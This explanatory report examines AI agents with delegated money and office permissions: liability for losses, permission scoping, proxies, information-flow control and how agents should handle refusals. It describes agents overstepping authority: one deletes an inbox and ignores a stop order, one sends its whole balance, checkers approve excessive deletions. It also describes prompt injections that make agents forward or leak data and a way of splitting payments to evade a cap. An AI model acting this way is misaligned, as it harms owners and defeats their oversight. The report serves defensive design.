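These regulations have no equivalent of the American exclusion for people to whom the customer gave access, so the argument is about consent. The owner can say that they consented to only £200, and the bank can reply that the owner handed over working card details and that the payment followed the agreed procedure. If the owner confirmed £600 in the bank's app, the owner will almost certainly lose. If the agent completed the check with a password the owner had shared, the outcome is less certain, but the bank probably still has the better argument because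 it never received the £200 instruction.

Another British rule entitles a customer to a refund if they agreed to a charge without knowing the exact amount and the payee took more than they could reasonably have expected. The rule suits a case where a hotel adds unexpected charges after a guest leaves. A customer would have a much weaker claim against an airline that showed a price of £600 before taking £600.

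The owner is much better protected if the bank itself enforces the limit. If the payment consent is capped at £200, the bank should refuse the £600 payment. If a fault lets it through, the owner has a strong claim to a refund because the payment was outside the recorded consent. Where a payment provider started the unauthorised payment, the owner's bank still pays the refund first, so the owner doesn't have to work out which firm made the mistake. The bank can then recover the money from the provider if the provider was at fault.

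### What the bank can see

The result of the flight case therefore depends largely on where the owner recorded the limit.

| Where the $200 limit is | What happens at $600 | Who bears the extra $400 |
|---|---|---|
| Only in the instruction to the agent | The bank pays | Probably the owner |
| On the card | The bank refuses | Nobody |
| In a British bank's consent record | The bank refuses, unless a fault lets the payment through | The bank, after such a fault |
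| In a signed mandate that nobody checks | The payment goes through | Unsettled, but the owner can prove the limit |

With an ordinary card payment, the bank receives the merchant's name, the amount and the date, so it cannot tell a $600 flight the owner wanted from one the agent bought by mistake. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) raises this problem in its coverage of a banking conference, where panellists discussed how banks could verify what shoppers had delegated to software.

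The proof of what a customer authorized is usually in the chat, and the AI company may hold the only full copy. If that company might have to pay, it has an interest in how people read the chat. Customers have an interest too, since someone who regrets a $600 holiday flight could claim to have set a $200 limit. A bank that refunded everyone who said so would attract false claims.

Even a complete record may not show why an agent went wrong. FINRA warned in its 2026 oversight report about agents exceeding their authority and noted that their many-step reasoning is hard to audit afterwards, according to The News International. The warning identifies a risk for brokers to manage but doesn't establish who bears the resulting losses.

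### What the firms' terms say

Securities trades fall outside Regulation E, so the broker's terms matter more for them. Robinhood tells customers that they are "ultimately responsible" for their agent's trades and assume all the risk. It disclaims responsibility for losses from an agent's decisions. It also makes customers responsible for checking that the agent is working as intended, although Robinhood warns in the same notice that AI-driven strategies may be "difficult to monitor or stop in real time".

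Its competitors have similar terms. Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026) compares the published terms of several platforms and finds that all of them put the risk of investment decisions on the customer. Public makes customers solely responsible for deciding whether a strategy suits them and for checking its instructions before they activate it. At Composer, SoFi's automated trading service, clients bear the risk of any departure from the logic of an AI-generated strategy. Coinbase customers take full responsibility for their trading activity.

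According to Finder, Robinhood's support staff can compare the customer's instruction with what the agent did. The comparison could show that an agent told to buy $200 of a stock bought $600, but Robinhood's terms would still leave the loss with the customer.

In the United States, the Securities Investor Protection Corporation (SIPC) protects up to $500,000 per customer, including up to $250,000 in cash, when a broker fails and customers' assets are missing. It doesn't compensate customers for an unwanted trade at a solvent broker, which leaves them with the wrong shares but no missing assets.

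A provider's terms do not always decide who bears the loss. American law bars banks from using their terms to waive consumers' rights under Regulation E. In Britain, when Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, the CMA (2026) said that consumer law applies to such products and that their terms must be fair. A clause that makes customers pay for every error, including errors only the provider could prevent, might be unfair, although the CMA has not said so. California is examining whether large banks unfairly shift losses to customers who let AI agents into their accounts, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026).

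### The $250,000 tip

Lobstar Wilde shows what can happen when an AI agent controls money directly, with no firm in between. An OpenAI employee built the agent in February 2026, gave it $50,000 and told it to "make no mistakes". On 22 February, within three days of going live, it tried to send a small cryptocurrency tip to a stranger on X but sent everything it held, Finder reports. By the agent's own estimate, that was worth about a quarter of a million dollars.

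The owner wanted the agent to send a small tip, but the agent had the power to send the whole balance. The agent wasn't connected to a brokerage account, so no broker's terms applied and no broker's support staff could help. People who pay by mistake can often sue to get their money back, but they have to find the recipient first, and the recipient may have spent it. A $10 cap on each tip would have protected the owner much better than a lawsuit.

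### What regulators have said

British regulators have said more about who must manage the risk than about who pays for a particular mistake. The FCA published its expectations in *Our approach to Agentic AI* in November 2026. Albu (2026) explains in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that regulated firms and their senior managers remain responsible for complying with the rules even if another company built the AI system. This prevents a bank from blaming its software supplier, but doesn't settle a dispute over a flight that the customer's own agent bought.

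The FCA also expects firms to prepare for customers who use agents to deal with them. Firms should work out how to tell that they are dealing with an agent, what consents exist, what the agent may do, and how the customer can get help if something goes wrong. They should also consider whether to accept payments that an agent instructs, and what liabilities they would take on if they did. A bank that followed this advice might learn about the $200 limit before paying $600, which would make it harder for the bank to argue that the limit did not concern it.

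AI companies may come under the same rules. Albu reports that a company whose agent provides payment services or financial advice may need FCA authorisation, even if it calls itself a technology provider. *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reports that the FCA later gave examples of good and poor practice and said that agents need clear limits to protect consumers.

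More detailed rules may follow. The FCA's planned framework for agents will also cover how they carry out transactions, according to PYMNTS. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard traces the idea to the priority recommendations of *The Mills Review*, a study of AI in retail finance that the FCA's board commissioned.

The FCA belongs to the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) with the CMA, the communications regulator Ofcom and the data protection regulator. On 30 October the four issued a joint statement, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), on how existing law applies to personal AI agents. In November they sent ministers a letter setting out what they expect of firms that sell these agents, according to the DRCF (2026). The law firm Wiggin quotes the forum's view that greater autonomy and opaque dealings between several agents "may make it harder to establish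 responsibility".

US Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said that businesses using AI agents cannot abdicate responsibility when something goes wrong, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions* (2026). This is close to the *Restatement*'s view of software as a tool. It holds a business responsible for its agent's mistakes, but the same reasoning applied to consumers would make the owner bear the $400 loss.

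### Should the customer or the provider pay?

The case for making customers pay is that they decide how much power to give the agent. The owner of the $600 ticket could have used a card with a $200 limit. An owner who expects a refund for every mistake has less reason to set one. Customers also know what they meant, and can often prevent a misunderstanding by typing a number instead of "cheap". If providers had to cover all such losses, they would probably refuse larger purchases or raise their prices, which would make careful customers pay for other people's mistakes.

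The case for making providers pay is that they can prevent many errors more cheaply than customers can. Suppose an agent overspends by $400 on one purchase in every 1,000, an average loss of 40 cents a purchase. A customer who values their time at $30 an hour and takes a minute to check each purchase spends 50 cents to avoid that loss, so checking isn't worth it. If the provider can add ordinary code that compares the price with the customer's limit, at a cost of one cent a purchase, that code is clearly worth writing. But a provider that bears none of the loss has little reason to write it, unless customers can compare error rates before choosing an agent. PYMNTS reports that a New York enforcement attorney wants AI providers to bear the losses when their software exceeds its instructions.

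Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, suggests deciding in advance who bears each loss, for example by assigning it to whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. Card companies did something similar when they introduced chips, putting the loss from certain counterfeit-card fraud on the party that had not adopted them. This gave shops and banks a strong reason to upgrade. A similar rule for agents could put the $400 loss on a provider that offered no enforceable spending limit, or on an owner who switched the limit off.

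This would work well for limits a computer can check, but less well for Wagman's example of a family holiday with a $5,000 budget. The agent books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach, and agrees to give up checked bags. It stays within the budget, and every merchant delivers what the agent ordered. The fault might lie with a vague instruction, a model that misread a clear one, or an airline's agent that negotiated worse terms.

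OpenAI avoids part of this problem in ChatGPT Wallet, launched in November, by having the user approve every purchase. Wagman expects that safeguard to disappear as people delegate more, and wants mandates to record conditions such as "nothing nonrefundable without asking me". Such a record would at least establish who was wrong about the flights. Wagman argues that the companies now writing the technical standards for agent payments are unlikely to settle who pays, because each would rather the loss fell on someone else.

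## Which of these controls carry over to agents with general tasks?

Suppose the owner of a small consultancy gives an AI agent access to the firm's email, files, calendar and cloud servers. The owner asks it to write a report from the sales folder, send it to Alice, who works for a client, arrange a meeting with her, and delete the test servers that nobody uses any more. Good permissions are much harder to write for these jobs than for rebalancing a portfolio, even though the jobs themselves are no harder.

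### Why permissions suit money

Financial permissions depend on five conditions. An account allows only a few kinds of action, and money gives a common unit for setting limits. Every request passes through a checkpoint that the agent doesn't control, and a ledger records what happened. Laws and contracts usually identify who bears a loss.

The office agent can take far more kinds of action. A Coinbase key has four permissions. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) counts 79 kinds of request that software can send to Gmail, 58 for Google Drive and 247 for the messaging service Slack. These counts understate the range of actions, because the same kind of Gmail request can send a birthday greeting, accept a contract or resign from a job.

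There is also no common unit. An order for $500 is half the size of an order for $1,000, but nobody can say how many calendar entries equal one deleted server. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, shows that it can be hard to say which of two permissions is smaller even when both are enough for the same task. Xu counts permission s as no larger than permission t if t allows everything that s allows:

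s ≤ t if and only if M(s) ⊆ M(t)

Here M(s) is the set of operations that s allows. Often neither set contains the other. For example, an agent can read information about a project in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service, with either of two permissions. The first covers 286 operations, some of which change data. The second is read-only but covers 565 operations across many more services. An owner who fears damage should choose the read-only permission, but one who fears leaks might prefer the first because it reaches fewer services.

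Xu found no single smallest set of permissions for about 30% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, which gives software access to Microsoft's office services. The same was true for 3.2% of tasks on Google's services. Xu generated the tasks from the companies' published tables, so these figures don't show how often working agents face this problem. But the difference between the companies suggests that narrower permissions could remove much of the problem. Microsoft also rates its permissions from 1 to 4, but the ratings are crude. One permission with the top rating gives access to 355 parts of the system, and another gives access to 11.

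The office has no checkpoint at first, but it can build one. The agent sends requests to several services, and no service receives the requests sent to the others. Microsoft (2026) describes agents that chain actions across systems without any single person approving each step. The software that connects the model to its tools could check every request, but *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) reports that common agent frameworks control which tools an agent has and do not authorise each call by default. An owner can add a proxy, a program that receives all the agent's requests and forwards only the permitted ones.

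Office services also keep records of what the agent did, such as sent mail, earlier versions of a file and a log of changes to the servers. But these records have no equivalent of an account balance. An owner who finds $3,600 in an account that should hold $10,000 can see at once that something is wrong, whereas a leaked file is still in its folder and looks the same as before.

Responsibility for losses is even less settled for agents with general tasks than for payments. Otsuka and colleagues reported in April 2026 that no jurisdiction had a liability framework for autonomous AI agents. Compensation also works less well, because a bank can refund $400 but nobody can make a leaked salary list secret again. The employees on that list may have had no say in whether the firm used an agent.

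### The controls compared

The office agent can use a version of every financial control, though some versions are much weaker than the original.

| Control in finance | Version for the office agent | How well it carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to view but not trade | Permission to read email but not send or delete it | Well, though reading is riskier |
| Expiry date | Access ends with the task | Well |
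| Revocation | The owner cuts off access at each service | Well for later actions; it cannot recall data |
| Separate funded account | Separate mailbox, folder and group of servers | Well against damage, less well against leaks |
| Checks on the exchange's servers | Checks by each service, a proxy or the operating system | Well, if the agent has no way round them |
| List of permitted markets or payees | List of recipients, folders and servers | Well, if the owner knows them in advance |
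| Spending cap | Cloud budget, or a limit on emails or deletions | Only where harm tracks money or volume |
| Withdrawal lock | Limits on where data may go | Partly, because data has many ways out |
| Approval of each order | Approval of rare, serious actions | Partly, because the owner must judge the content |

Separate permissions for reading and writing are useful in almost any job. An agent preparing a report from a sales folder needs to read the files but not change them. However, companies sometimes ask for more access than they need. Zhu and colleagues examined the permissions that ChatGPT and Claude requested to connect to other services, and found six cases in which a smaller set would have been enough. ChatGPT's Gmail connection was advertised as read-only, but the permissions it requested also allowed ChatGPT to change and delete emails.

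Read access is more dangerous in an office than on an exchange, where seeing an account balance doesn't let anyone spend it. Permission to read email can give someone control of the owner's other accounts, because they can ask another website to reset the password and then open the link it emails.

Expiry fits office work well because most tasks end. The agent may need to write to Alice this week but probably won't next month. Noyan writes in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* that many firms instead give an agent every tool its role might need and leave them all switched on. The paper proposes choosing the tools for each task, since an agent can't misuse a credential it doesn't have.

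Revoking an agent's access stops its next request but not everything it has already started. If the agent has created a rule that forwards incoming mail to another address, the mail service will keep forwarding after the owner cuts off the agent. Zhou and Zhang add that information the agent has already stored needs separate controls, and that nobody can recall information once a recipient has it. An owner who revokes access should therefore also check for forwarding rules, shared links, scheduled jobs and new keys.

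A separate workspace limits the damage an agent can do, much as a separately funded account does. The owner can give the agent its own mailbox, a copy of the sales folder and a group of test servers. If the agent deletes everything it can reach, the firm loses only those. However, while an agent with $10,000 in its own account cannot touch the rest of the owner's money, copying a secret file into the agent's workspace gives the secret a second place to leak from, so the owner has to leave secrets out.

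Enforcement outside the agent also carries over. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and didn't stop when she told it to. A mail service that had never given the agent permission to delete would have refused the first deletion request. AWS lists it as a common mistake to rely on the agent's own judgement with no independent check at the tool or API.

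An agent that can run its own programs on a server might bypass a proxy, so the operating system has to enforce the restrictions. *Permission Denied* (2026) describes a test framework that limits which websites a coding agent can reach, which files it can open and whether it has administrator powers. Every program the agent starts inherits these limits, so the agent can't escape them by starting another program.

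### When caps stop working

If an agent takes N actions and none does more harm than h, the total harm is at most N × h. A limit on the number of orders is useful on an exchange because another limit caps h. Twenty purchases of up to $500 each, without borrowing, can't lose more than $10,000. A limit of 20 emails a day caps N but not h. One email that gives a competitor the firm's client list could do more harm than a thousand copies of a newsletter sent to the wrong list.

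Caps still work for the parts of the job where harm grows with money or volume. The owner can set a monthly budget for cloud servers so an agent stuck in a loop can't rent 500 of them. A limit on messages per hour protects clients from a flood of duplicates. A limit on deletions gives the owner time to notice an agent clearing out the wrong folder, but it doesn't help if the first thing the agent deletes is the customer database.

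Limits on the amount of outgoing data have the same weakness. They might stop an agent from copying the whole file store to another company, but not from sending the customer database password, which fits on one line.

### From withdrawal locks to limits on data

For an office agent, the equivalent of a withdrawal lock is a limit on where it can send information, such as a rule that it may email only colleagues and Alice. This blocks the simplest theft, in which an attacker plants text instructing the agent to send the salary list to a stranger.

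The lock can fail in the same way as a trade-only key, which thieves used to empty accounts through permitted trades. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) gives an example in which a user gets tired of approval prompts and permanently allows a file-search tool for one project folder. But the permission applies to the whole tool, so the agent can also search the user's home folder. It finds sensitive files there and sends them out with an email tool that the user has also approved, all within its permissions.

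Any agent that can read a secret and write to an outside channel can leak the secret. Email is the most obvious channel, but the agent that arranges the meeting could also put the salary list in the description of a calendar invitation. It could share a document, publish a file on one of the firm's web servers, or request a web page whose address contains the stolen text. Blocking only email still lets the secret out through these channels, just as banning only withdrawals still lets an account lose its money by buying any coin at any price.

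One remedy is to ban dangerous combinations of permissions. Noyan's design includes such bans, so the owner could rule that no task may have access to both the salary folder and an outside channel. But a firm with several agents has to consider their permissions together. One agent might be able to read salaries and another to email clients, and the two could pass text to each other. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes checking all of a firm's permissions for such combinations before the agents start work.

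Another remedy, called information-flow control, is to attach the restriction to the data. The salary list gets a "staff only" label, and so does anything the agent produces from it. If the agent tries to send labelled text to Alice, ordinary code blocks it. Zhou and Zhang describe several systems of this kind. One, CaMeL, separates planning from data processing, records where each value came from, and checks those origins whenever the agent uses a tool.

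Labels spread, however. If the sales report contains one average calculated from the salary list, the whole report may become "staff only", and the agent can't send it. Somebody then has to decide that the average is harmless and remove the label, which takes the kind of judgement about meaning that the labels were supposed to make unnecessary.

### No scope says "only if it serves the task"

The cloud company can check who is asking to delete a server, which server they name and whether it has a "test" tag. It cannot check whether the deletion serves the owner's purpose, because only Monday's request records that purpose. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) makes the same point about email. Deleting an email may be right when the owner wants to clear out rubbish and wrong when the owner wants a summary of the inbox, but the mail service receives the same request in both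 cases.

Let T be the set of actions the task needs, E the set that the controls allow, and P the set that the owner would accept. Good permissions satisfy:

T ⊆ E ⊆ P

If an agent can't take every action its task requires, it can't finish the job. If its permissions are too broad, it can do things the owner would object to. Narrower permissions reduce what the agent can do, but nobody can set the right limits without knowing what the owner would accept. The people and programs setting the permissions may not know this, for several reasons.

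The owner's limits can get lost between systems. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who allows an agent to send one particular summary to Alice. The software records this permission correctly, but then gives the agent a credential for sending mail in general. The mail service finds the credential valid, so it would deliver any text to anyone.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists five levels at which someone has to set limits. For an agent emailing a report, the questions are whether it has an email tool, whether the current step needs that tool, who the recipient is, how much of each file the model can see, and what any helper agent may do. A "send mail" scope covers only the first.

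Often the owner has never stated the limits of the agent's authority. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on 128 jobs such as restarting services and deleting old files. Each product has an automatic mode in which a second language model approves or blocks the agent's actions. In one job, a user asked the agent to remove old files from a range of experiments. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files too, and the second model approved.

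The checkers approved between 54% and 93% of the actions that went beyond the user's authority, and stronger checking models didn't fix this. With a stronger model, Claude Code wrongly approved far fewer actions, but only because the model refused to give a verdict on the doubtful cases and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. The number of legitimate actions it blocked also rose from 23 to 134 out of 224.

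The researchers then found that for 132 of the 143 excessive actions, the rule the agent had broken appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the tools had returned. When they added a sentence stating whose files and which parts of the system the user meant, the checkers approved only 8% to 26% of those actions and blocked fewer legitimate ones. Most of the mistakes had come from a missing instruction, which no checker, however capable, could reliably make up for.

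The owner's wishes can also depend on facts that change. If a colleague starts using one of the test servers on Tuesday, the owner no longer wants the agent to delete it on Wednesday, even though the permission, the server's name and the request haven't changed. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) describes this as a call that remains permitted although the evidence supporting it is out of date.

### Deriving permissions from the task

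Several research groups have tried to set E automatically for each task. MiniScope does this with ordinary mathematics. It first reads a service's documentation to find out which requests each OAuth scope allows, and arranges the scopes from narrow to broad. When the owner asks for something, the agent submits a plan listing the requests it intends to make. MiniScope then solves this problem:

minimise Σ cost(v) × x(v), so that every request in the plan has at least one scope that allows it

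Here x(v) is 1 if MiniScope selects scope v and 0 if it doesn't, and cost(v) is the number of kinds of request that v allows. MiniScope prompts the owner to approve any selected scopes that the agent doesn't already have. It keeps the owner's real credentials away from the agent and checks each request before forwarding it.

In one example, a user asks an agent to reply to the latest email about an event. The agent first gets permission to read email. The email contains an instruction to delete it after replying, and the agent adds the deletion to its plan. MiniScope must then request full access to Gmail, including deletion, which gives the user a chance to notice that something is wrong.

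Zhu and colleagues tested the system on invented requests for ten real applications, and it added 1% to 6% to the running time. When they gave the same job to language models, commercial models found the smallest set of permissions in 70% to 83% of cases and open models in 20% to 34%. A solver can give the exact answer on an ordinary laptop, so there is little reason to use a model for this step, even though newer models may do better.

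MiniScope can't prevent misuse within a scope the owner has approved. Once the agent has permission to send email, planted text can change the recipient without triggering a new permission request. MiniScope also doesn't evaluate the agent's plan. Zhou and Zhang compare a plan that analyses approved records on the firm's own computer with one that sends a larger set of records to an outside service. The second plan might be a bad one even if it needs every permission requested. Zhou and Zhang suggest first looking for an adequate plan that works with the permissions the agent already has.

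Tsai and Bagdasarian's system, Conseca, uses a language model to write a new set of rules for each task, based on the owner's request and information that an attacker is unlikely to control, such as the names of colleagues and folders. For a request to answer urgent work emails, the rules might allow messages only from the owner to addresses at the firm, with "urgent" in the subject line, and forbid all deletions. Ordinary code then enforces the rules. The model never sees the contents of incoming mail, so text planted in an email can't change the rules.

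On 20 office tasks, an agent with no restrictions completed 14 on average, an agent with Conseca completed 12, and an agent under a fixed rule against changing anything completed none. The researchers also planted an email asking the agent to forward security warnings to an employee. The unrestricted agent forwarded them even when its task was only to sort the mail. Conseca blocked the forwarding except when the user had asked the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails. The test was small and the researchers wrote the tasks themselves, but it shows that rules can be adapted to a task's purpose to some extent.

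Conseca's protection against planted text also limits what it can do. If the owner says "do what my manager's email asks", the model writing the rules can't read the email and so can't predict which actions to allow. The rules also depend on how well that model interprets the owner's request. A rule can easily check whether a subject line contains "urgent", but that is weak evidence that the message deserved a reply.

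### What OAuth assumes

Most of these systems build on OAuth, which assumes that a person is at a browser when an application asks for access. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that OAuth handles one step of delegation well, from a person to an application, but not longer chains. The person also approves the scope of access at the start, before an AI agent has decided what to do. One proposed extension asks the person again whenever the agent needs new consent, but Otsuka and colleagues doubt that people could keep up with so many requests.

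Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, object that an OAuth token's contents are fixed once a server issues it. They propose treating delegation more like a contract, with conditions that a server checks each time the agent acts. Their system keeps a live graph of people, agents, files and delegations. An agent may open a file only if an unbroken chain of valid delegations leads to the agent from a person with access to the file, and the agent is currently working in a part of the organisation that covers the file.

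Suppose the owner's main agent asks a helper to read a design document, and the document contains an instruction to publish the firm's code. The helper may try to follow the instruction, but the server refuses because nobody has delegated code access to the helper. Ibrahim and Li prove that every agent their system authorises meets the conditions above. In their largest test, with about 786,000 recorded relationships, the median check took under 7 milliseconds.

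The proof covers who delegated what to whom, and where, but not why the agent is acting. A planted instruction can't give the helper more authority, but it can influence how the helper uses the authority it has, for example by making it leave a warning out of its summary. The guarantee holds only if every request passes through the checks.

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems. They checked whether each system required little work from the user, defined its rules precisely, and enforced them without depending on a model's judgement. No system fully met all three criteria. The five commercial agents they tried mostly made users choose between frequent permission prompts and an automatic reviewer that users could not inspect or control.

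### The case for relying on judgement

Detailed permissions may take too much work to manage. The owner of the consultancy would have to list folders, recipients and servers for every task, and update the lists whenever a client or project changed. Firms give new employees fairly broad access, explain the job, and deal with problems as they arise. An agent that understands the job could work the same way, with monitoring to catch its mistakes.

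Evidence suggests that people are bad at writing standing rules. Yan had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what they had asked for. One group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Of the 245 excessive actions the agent attempted in this group, 148 went ahead, 133 of them because the participant approved them. People who reviewed every action blocked about 20 percentage points more of the excessive ones, and an automatic reviewer also did better than the rules.

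Language models can also follow written instructions that no permission system can express. When Yang, Zhou and colleagues reran their 128 jobs with the limits stated in the request, none of the three agents proposed an excessive action in any of the 384 runs. Writing "only my own files, and only in the test area" takes a few seconds, while creating a credential with the same limits might take an hour, if the service supports it at all.

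Telling agents how powerful their tools are helps too. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) found that this information reduced unnecessary use of powerful tools by up to 19.3 percentage points. The information and an instruction to use the least powerful tool that could do the job together raised the share of tasks the best-performing set-up completed safely from 18.8% to 51.1%.

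These results support giving clear instructions, but not relying on them alone. Even in that set-up, almost half the tasks did not end safely. The 384 clean runs involved no attacker, and the researchers already knew the correct answers when they wrote the limits. A real owner has to think of the limit first. An owner who asks an agent to delete old files may not remember that a colleague's files are in the same folder.

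Agents also become more likely to use unnecessarily powerful tools when weaker ones fail. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models a choice between three limited tools and three powerful ones, any of which could do the job. Six models used a powerful tool unnecessarily in more than 30% of 544 scenarios. The researchers then made the limited tools fail with temporary faults such as connection errors. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool straight away in five scenarios. It switched to one in 13 scenarios after trying one limited tool, and in 35 after trying two. Newer models have since replaced those tested, and the researchers showed that training can reduce the unnecessary use of powerful tools.

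Monitoring also has gaps. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* cites Anthropic's finding that its two-stage checker for Claude Code missed 17% of 52 overeager actions, or about nine (2026). An owner can accept that miss rate for changed files, but not for a leaked client list.

The choice of control should therefore depend on how bad and how permanent a mistake would be. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) suggests a similar approach, in which authority can change during a task and more consequential changes face more obstacles. Fixed permissions should cover the few actions that could ruin the firm, and judgement and monitoring can handle the rest. An owner can list the ruinous actions and will rarely have to revise the list.

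For Monday's jobs, the owner could let the agent read the sales folder and the calendar, and write drafts freely in its own folder. The agent could send mail and invitations only to colleagues and Alice, and would have no other way to send data out. It would have no access to salaries or passwords. It could switch off servers tagged as tests but not delete them. The cloud company would delete them after two weeks unless someone had switched them back on. If a colleague had been using one, they would lose a morning's work instead of the server.

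## What should an agent do when a permission stops it?

The consultancy's agent can switch off test servers but not delete them. If the owner forgets this and tells it to delete one, the cloud company will refuse the request, and the agent first has to work out why. Programmers usually want software to recover from errors without help, by trying again or finding another method, but that is only right when a computer has failed, not when somebody has set a limit on purpose.

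### Five kinds of refusal

Exchanges and banks publish lists of the errors their systems return. The examples below come from Kraken's *Error messages*, Bitvavo's *API error messages*, the British building society Nationwide and Open Banking UK.

| Reason for the refusal | Example | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| The owner never granted the permission | Kraken: "Permission denied" | Ask the owner |
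| The request exceeds a cap | Nationwide: the payment "has breached the allowed limit" | Wait for the next period, if that would help, or ask |
| The consent has expired or somebody has cancelled it | Open Banking UK: an error for any consent not in force | Stop the job |
| The agent has sent too many requests | Bitvavo: a rate-limit error with a time for the next request | Wait, then send the same request |
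| The market has halted | Kraken: the market is in "cancel_only" mode | Wait, then work out the trade again |

The rate limit is the only restriction after which an agent can simply retry, because it needs no extra authority and Bitvavo tells it when to try again. Bitvavo allows 1,000 requests a minute, with some requests counting for more than others, and blocks the IP address of software that ignores the limit. A rebalancing agent needs only a few requests a day, so if it reaches the limit, it is probably stuck in a loop and should stop.

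When a payment exceeds a cap, the agent has to find out which cap, because waiting only helps with some of them. If the savings agent has used up its £300 for July, an £80 payment will go through on 1 August. But a £120 payment will never go through under a consent that allows £100 at a time.

When a consent expires on a date the owner chose months ago, the agent can reasonably ask whether they want to renew it. A cancelled consent usually means that the owner has changed their mind. Open Banking UK's standard has a separate status for each, along with a field for the reason. Kraken's "Invalid key" error is less helpful because it covers a missing or mistyped key as well as one the owner has revoked. After several of these errors, Kraken locks the account for a few minutes, and every further attempt with the same key restarts the wait. An agent that keeps trying a revoked key can therefore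 keep the owner's account locked, even though the agent can no longer trade.

When a market halts, the agent should wait and then recalculate its order once trading resumes. Suppose bitcoin has risen by 10% and the agent is about to sell $240 when Kraken stops accepting new orders. If bitcoin is up only 5% when trading resumes, the agent should sell $120.

Some errors leave it unclear whether the venue refused the request. Kraken warns that an order may have gone through even though the request timed out, and Bitvavo's "unknown error" leaves the same doubt. An agent that resends the $240 sale could sell $480, so it must check its open and completed orders before resending.

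### Checking before acting

An agent can avoid some refusals by finding out in advance what it may do. Coinbase's *Get API Key Permissions* describes a request that returns whether a key can view, trade and transfer, and which portfolio it belongs to. The request needs only the View permission. The rebalancing agent could send this request on the day its owner sets it up. If the key can't trade, the owner can fix that straight away, instead of finding out weeks later when bitcoin's price has moved. If the key can transfer money, the agent should tell the owner, because rebalancing doesn't require that permission.

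A British payment provider can check the status of a consent at any time. It can also ask the bank whether the account holds enough for a particular payment, but the bank answers only if the customer has authorised the consent and the consent is still in force. The provider can therefore find out that the consent has expired or that the account is short of money before the savings agent promises to move £80 on Friday.

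These checks leave gaps. Coinbase's reply has no field for the owner's trading limits, so a key with permission to trade may still be unable to place a $720 order. The funds check covers the money in the account, so the provider has to track separately how much of the monthly limit remains. That check's result can also go out of date, for instance if the rent leaves the account an hour later. An agent shouldn't try to find the trading limit by sending larger and larger orders, since every order the exchange accepts is a real trade.

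### Stop, make safe, report and ask

The owner capped orders at $500, so after bitcoin falls by 30%, the exchange refuses the $720 buy order that would bring bitcoin back to 60% of the account.

The agent should first stop sending that order and variations on it. It should then make sure that the account can safely wait for the owner. That takes little work here, because the agent has bought nothing and the account just holds 51% bitcoin instead of 60%. The agent should also cancel any pending orders that made sense only alongside this purchase. It can usually still do so. Coinbase's trading limits never block a cancellation, and neither does a halted market at Kraken.

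Next, the agent should send the owner a more useful report than "Order rejected." The agent should name the order and the limit that blocked it, explain what it has and hasn't done, and estimate what waiting will cost. Before the owner replies, the delay costs $72 in missed gains on the $720 if bitcoin rises by 10%, or saves $72 if it falls by 10%. These figures let the owner see that the decision can wait until after dinner.

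The agent should then ask for the smallest extra authority it needs to finish the job. Raising the limit to $1,000 would work, but the higher limit would also apply to every later order, including any that an attacker caused. Permission for one purchase of up to $720 of bitcoin, valid for an hour, would be enough. If the exchange can't grant that, the owner can place the order by hand, and the agent needs no new authority.

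*AC4A* (2026) describes an access-control system that treats refusals as a normal part of an agent's work and lets the owner choose how the agent responds. The agent can ask the owner for the specific access it was refused, retry until software has set the right permissions automatically, or skip the action. The paper rates the system as most secure when the owner creates permissions by hand and the agent either asks or skips. These response settings are instructions in the agent's prompt, so a misled agent might ignore them, but the system would still deny it access.

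The agent also has to stop asking at some point, because a request every ten minutes would only wear the owner down. It is better to send one clear request, then a reminder only if something important has changed.

### The duty to stay within authority

Under Section 8.09 of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, human agents have a duty to act only within their actual authority and to follow the lawful instructions of the person they act for. Software can't owe a legal duty, but this is still a good design standard because it counters the most tempting excuse for working around a limit.

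An agent's actual authority depends on everything it knows about the owner's wishes, so the owner's request for 60% bitcoin doesn't authorize every way of restoring 60%. The owner also capped each order at $500. The two instructions conflict today, probably because the owner never pictured a 30% fall. The agent has no good way to tell which one the owner would give up, but the owner can settle it in seconds.

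An agent should not work around a permission that stops it, though it would be useless if it stopped at every obstacle. A human assistant who finds a shop closed can go to another, because nobody closed the shop to prevent the purchase. But a cap or a cancelled consent is a decision about what the agent may do, and an agent that works around it overrules whoever made that decision.

### Splitting a payment to fit

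The agent could buy $500 of bitcoin and then another $220. If the daily limit is $1,000, the exchange will accept both orders. But the owner may have set the $500 cap so they could review any larger trade first, and splitting a $720 trade into two orders would bypass that review.

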